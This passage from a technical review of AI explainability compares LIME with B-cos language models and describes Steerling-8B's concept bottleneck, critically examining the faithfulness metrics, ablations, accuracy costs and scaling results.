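| Model | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never retrained | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
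| Trained on window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Trained on window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

Fidelity fell by 9.1% for the original model. Ozechi attributes this to data drift, but the model trained on window 4 also had lower fidelity on that window than on window 1, which it had never seen, so distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation. The later transactions may have been harder to explain with five features, since the importance scores also became more evenly spread.

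Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still applied to models retrained on all the data up to each window. Replacing the features named in the original model's explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing those named in the retrained model's explanations, and at least 13.7 times the effect of replacing random features. In this test, the shortfall came mostly with the first change of model and did not grow from window to window, so even a recently retrained predictor needs new explanations. The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, and it includes neither LIME nor a learned explainer.

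## Language models trained to be interpretable: B-cos models and Steerling-8B

Most of the experiments so far used tables with a few dozen columns and models small enough to train quickly. Text is a harder test because a film review can contain hundreds of words, one word can reverse the meaning of the next, and few developers can afford to train a large language model from scratch to make it explainable. Two recent projects show how far the earlier results apply to language models. B-cos language models are made by converting existing networks during fine-tuning, and their developers compared them directly with LIME. The company Guide Labs built interpretability into the training of Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, from the start.

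### A network that collapses into one linear map

An ordinary layer in a neural network multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, called a bias. Most other operations in a language model also amount to multiplying by weights, except that these weights depend on the text. Holding every weight at the value it takes for one particular input $x$ lets the layers multiply together into a single matrix:

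$$f(x) = W_L(x)\cdots W_1(x)\,x + b(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$$

Each token (a word or piece of a word) contributes its own part of $W(x)x$. In an ordinary model these contributions don't add up to the output, because the biases leave a term $b(x)$ that belongs to no token. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, remove every bias, so the contributions add up exactly. They also change how each layer multiplies:

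$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \;\lvert\cos(x, \hat{w})\rvert^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. A larger $B$ weakens the response to poorly matched inputs. For an input of length 2, the responses are:

| Cosine | $B=1$ | $B=1.5$ | $B=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
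| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

A B-cos unit can respond strongly only when the input resembles its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) had already converted trained image networks into B-cos models in *B-cosification*.

The result has the same form as a self-explaining network, but the coefficients come from the layers themselves rather than from a separate network that could set them freely. The explanation is exact, but it holds $W(x)$ fixed, so a token's score leaves out its effect on the weights applied to other tokens. If "not" works mainly by changing how the model processes "good", much of its effect will appear in the score for "good". Wang and colleagues report a problem of this kind, in which the phrase "not good" tends to get a sensible total, but the score for "good" alone is positive in some texts and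 negative in others.

### B-cos explanations compared with LIME

Wang and colleagues converted BERT, a widely used text model, for three classification tasks: news topics (AG News), opinions in film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). They used three measures of faithfulness:

- Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Higher is better.
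- Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens. Lower is better, and a negative value means the model became more confident.
- The sequence pointing game joins passages from different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on its own passage. Raw attention weights, which are the same for every class, score 50.

The table compares B-cos with LIME and with the best of six post-hoc methods, including LIME, on an ordinary BERT:

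| Dataset | Measure | LIME | Best post-hoc score | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Comprehensiveness | 45.0 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| | Pointing game | 80.3 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | Comprehensiveness | 51.5 | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| | Sufficiency | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.9 |
| | Pointing game | 60.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain | Comprehensiveness | 22.6 | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| | Sufficiency | 14.3 | 2.4 | −4.9 |
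| | Pointing game | 57.6 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

B-cos beat LIME on all nine scores and the best post-hoc method on eight. The exception is the pointing game on IMDB, where a sampling method for Shapley values did slightly better.

For hate speech, an ablation shows how much of this gain came from the training. Wang and colleagues extracted the same kind of linear map from an ordinary BERT, ignoring its biases. They also applied a simpler explainer, which multiplies each input by its gradient, to both networks:

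| Explainer and network | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ordinary BERT | 22.6 | 14.3 | 57.6 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary BERT | 19.2 | 18.9 | 47.2 |
| Gradient times input, B-cos BERT | 44.9 | −0.6 | 53.6 |
| Linear map, ordinary BERT | 44.9 | 2.8 | 70.2 |
| Linear map, B-cos BERT | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |

Replacing LIME with the linear map, without retraining, accounts for 60% to 63% of the total gain on each measure, and converting the network accounts for the rest. Both explainers improved on the converted network, so the training seems to help, though LIME's score on that network is missing.

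Comprehensiveness is an unreliable measure for comparing two networks, because masking may change one network's output more than the other's regardless of which tokens the explanation ranks highest. Changing only the loss function used to train the B-cos model raised its comprehensiveness from 49.2 to 59.7, while the other two scores got slightly worse. Scoring a random ranking of tokens on each network would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the explanations.

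The experiments also include Saloss, an older training penalty meant to make explanations more faithful. LIME scored worse on the Saloss network than on the ordinary one in seven of the nine comparisons. So although ExpO made tabular networks easier for LIME to explain, not every explainability penalty does the same for text networks.

In a human study, five annotators rated explanations of 100 texts on which the ordinary and B-cos models made the same prediction. Compared with three post-hoc alternatives, they found the B-cos explanations significantly easier to understand and agreed with them more. Such ratings can't show that the explanations are faithful.

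### What B-cos training costs

On IMDB, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 91.00%, which is about 50% more errors. Wang and colleagues describe the drop on the other two datasets as about 1%, but in their ablation table the drop for hate speech is 2.1 percentage points. Twenty extra passes of B-cos pretraining on unlabelled text raised IMDB accuracy to 92.87%, but took more than eight times as many training steps.

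Without that extra pretraining, the B-cos model reached its best validation result after 4,330 steps, compared with 6,670 for ordinary fine-tuning. Each B-cos step needs some extra arithmetic, so the saving in time may be smaller. Explanations on IMDB then took 0.08 seconds each, compared with 6.82 seconds for LIME on the same GPU. If training takes no longer, B-cos saves time from the first explanation. But extracting the linear map from an ordinary BERT should be about as fast, so the speed advantage, like that of pre hoc training, comes mostly from the explanation method.

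The conversion can also make a model more biased. In the hate-speech test set, 49% of posts containing the word "black" are labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them toxic, while B-cos labeled 57% toxic at the recommended $B$ of 1.5 and 74% at 2.5. A large $B$ makes the model rely on fewer tokens, which shortens the explanations but encourages crude associations. The explanations might help a developer notice this bias.

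Wang and colleagues also converted two small text generators, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, into B-cos models, and both still predicted text about as well as before. In tests where the decisive earlier words were known, B-cos ranked those words as high as the post-hoc methods did, or higher. On grammar, B-cos scored 0.70 with Llama, and the best post-hoc method scored 0.62. However, the post-hoc method that came closest to B-cos on GPT-2 was not tested on Llama, and LIME was not tested on either model.

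### Making missing words familiar

LIME deletes words from a text, and the altered versions may be unlike anything the model saw in training. When a review is missing a third of its words, the model's output partly reflects how it handles damaged text. Burger's noise similarly produced impossible census records. B-cos training doesn't address this problem, which also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both metrics depend on masking.

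In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include this fault in a general argument against post-hoc methods. They call an explanation faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal state, and if the change is of a kind the model encountered in training. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it guarantees neither condition, though a post-hoc method may still satisfy both.

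Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, rather than only to predict the next token, so replacing a word with the mask gives it a familiar kind of input. This answers the objection to deletion more directly than better sampling could, because it changes which inputs the model can handle.

LIME could use the same repair. If it removed words from Steerling's input by masking them, its altered copies would also resemble the model's training data. But the mask marks a place where an unknown word belongs, so if the surrounding text makes the word obvious, the model can infer it. The word will then appear unimportant even if the prediction depends on it.

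Steerling's input explanations come from a post-hoc method, Integrated Gradients. It moves each token's internal representation in small steps from the mask to the real token and averages the gradients along the way. The model was trained on the two ends of this path, but the points between them are blends of a mask and a token, which the training procedure does not produce. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as made up of states on which the model was trained. The paper's interpretability metrics also do not test whether the scores predict the effect of masking a token.

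### Splitting each prediction into concepts

Steerling's more distinctive explanation comes from a concept bottleneck, a layer that represents the input as a list of named concepts before the final prediction. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. For Steerling, Guide Labs first used language models to build a library of 33,732 concepts and to label about 11 billion passages of training text with those concepts.

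The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores every possible token. It splits the network's internal state $h$ into three parts, and because the final step is linear, the score (logit) of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{score}(y) = w_y\cdot h = w_y\cdot\hat{k} + w_y\cdot\hat{u} + w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here $w_y$ is the final step's list of weights for token $y$. The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of labelled concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts, about three times as numerous, which the model learns for itself. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. Suppose the model is drafting a letter to a loan applicant, and the word "declined" has a score of 3.5:

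| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Labelled concept "household debt" | 1.6 |
| Labelled concept "late payment" | 0.6 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 0.9 |
| Remainder | 0.4 |
| **Score for "declined"** | **3.5** |

Taking "household debt" out of the sum, with everything else held fixed, lowers the score by exactly 1.6. LIME's coefficients offer no such guarantee.

But the three parts add up exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, and they would do so even if the concepts were random. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a finished model's internal states as sums of learned features, gives an equally exact split if one keeps its error as a remainder. Training a model to be interpretable can add a smaller remainder and concepts named in advance. Guide Labs randomly drops part of the remainder during training to encourage the model to use the concepts.

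The split also explains only the last step, not how an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters computes how active "household debt" is. A concept may carry information that its name omits. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output.

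The unlabelled concepts are a larger gap in the model's interpretability. They are trained to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts miss, so they can represent almost anything. Working out what they mean after training is post-hoc interpretation, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this for some of them, including one for British spelling and one for typing errors.

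### Metrics that the training targets

The paper does not compare Steerling's explanations with LIME, SHAP or any other post-hoc attribution method. Madsen and colleagues instead track four metrics of their own:

| Metric | Better | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
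| Share of the score from concepts | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and their names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling's detection error, which rounds to 0.002, is weak evidence that it detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In one test, Guide Labs' labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a detector that gave every concept the same average probability, regardless of the text, would have an error of about 0.0023.

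The share from concepts combines the labelled and unlabelled parts. In the letter example it would be 3.1 out of 3.5, or 0.89. The share would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 0.1 and the unlabelled ones 3.0, although a reader would then learn almost nothing. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, cites a share of over 84% as evidence that the model uses its concepts, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the prediction comes from concepts a person can interpret.

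Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that training directly targets the first three metrics. They present the fourth as an independent check, in which a language model judges whether the tokens a concept promotes most strongly match the concept's name. In smaller models, this match improved with more training compute even though no loss targeted it. The check is less independent for Steerling, because mid-training added a loss that rewards the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when that concept is switched on.

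The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the broader objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The additive layer partly answers this, since the concepts do enter the final sum. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names. Before mid-training, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active when the researchers added those concepts' directions to the network's internal states. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these additions, which improved the results but made the test less independent.

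People have checked the concept library but not how the model uses it. Nine annotators saw only the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that 55% of the word lists formed a recognisable idea and 17% were incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well each name fit, giving machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

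### What interpretability costs at scale

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens and added another 150 billion in mid-training. The concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6, about 11% below the 57.8 average for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so Steerling would probably have scored somewhat lower even without the concept layer. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4 average for five comparable models.

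Pairs of smaller models trained with and without the concept layer give a better test of how much the layer hurts performance. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a web summary of the paper, says both kinds improve at the same rate with more compute, with a small constant gap between them. But in the paper's fitted curves for diffusion models, the gap narrowed over the range tested. Ten times more compute reduced the best achievable loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

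Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the size of the concept library, which stays the same as the models grow. In a network with ten million parameters, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of them. That handicap shrinks as the models grow, so results from the smaller models can't establish whether the gap eventually disappears or levels off. The results contradict the idea that the gap must grow with scale. Measuring it at Steerling's size would require training a second eight-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer.
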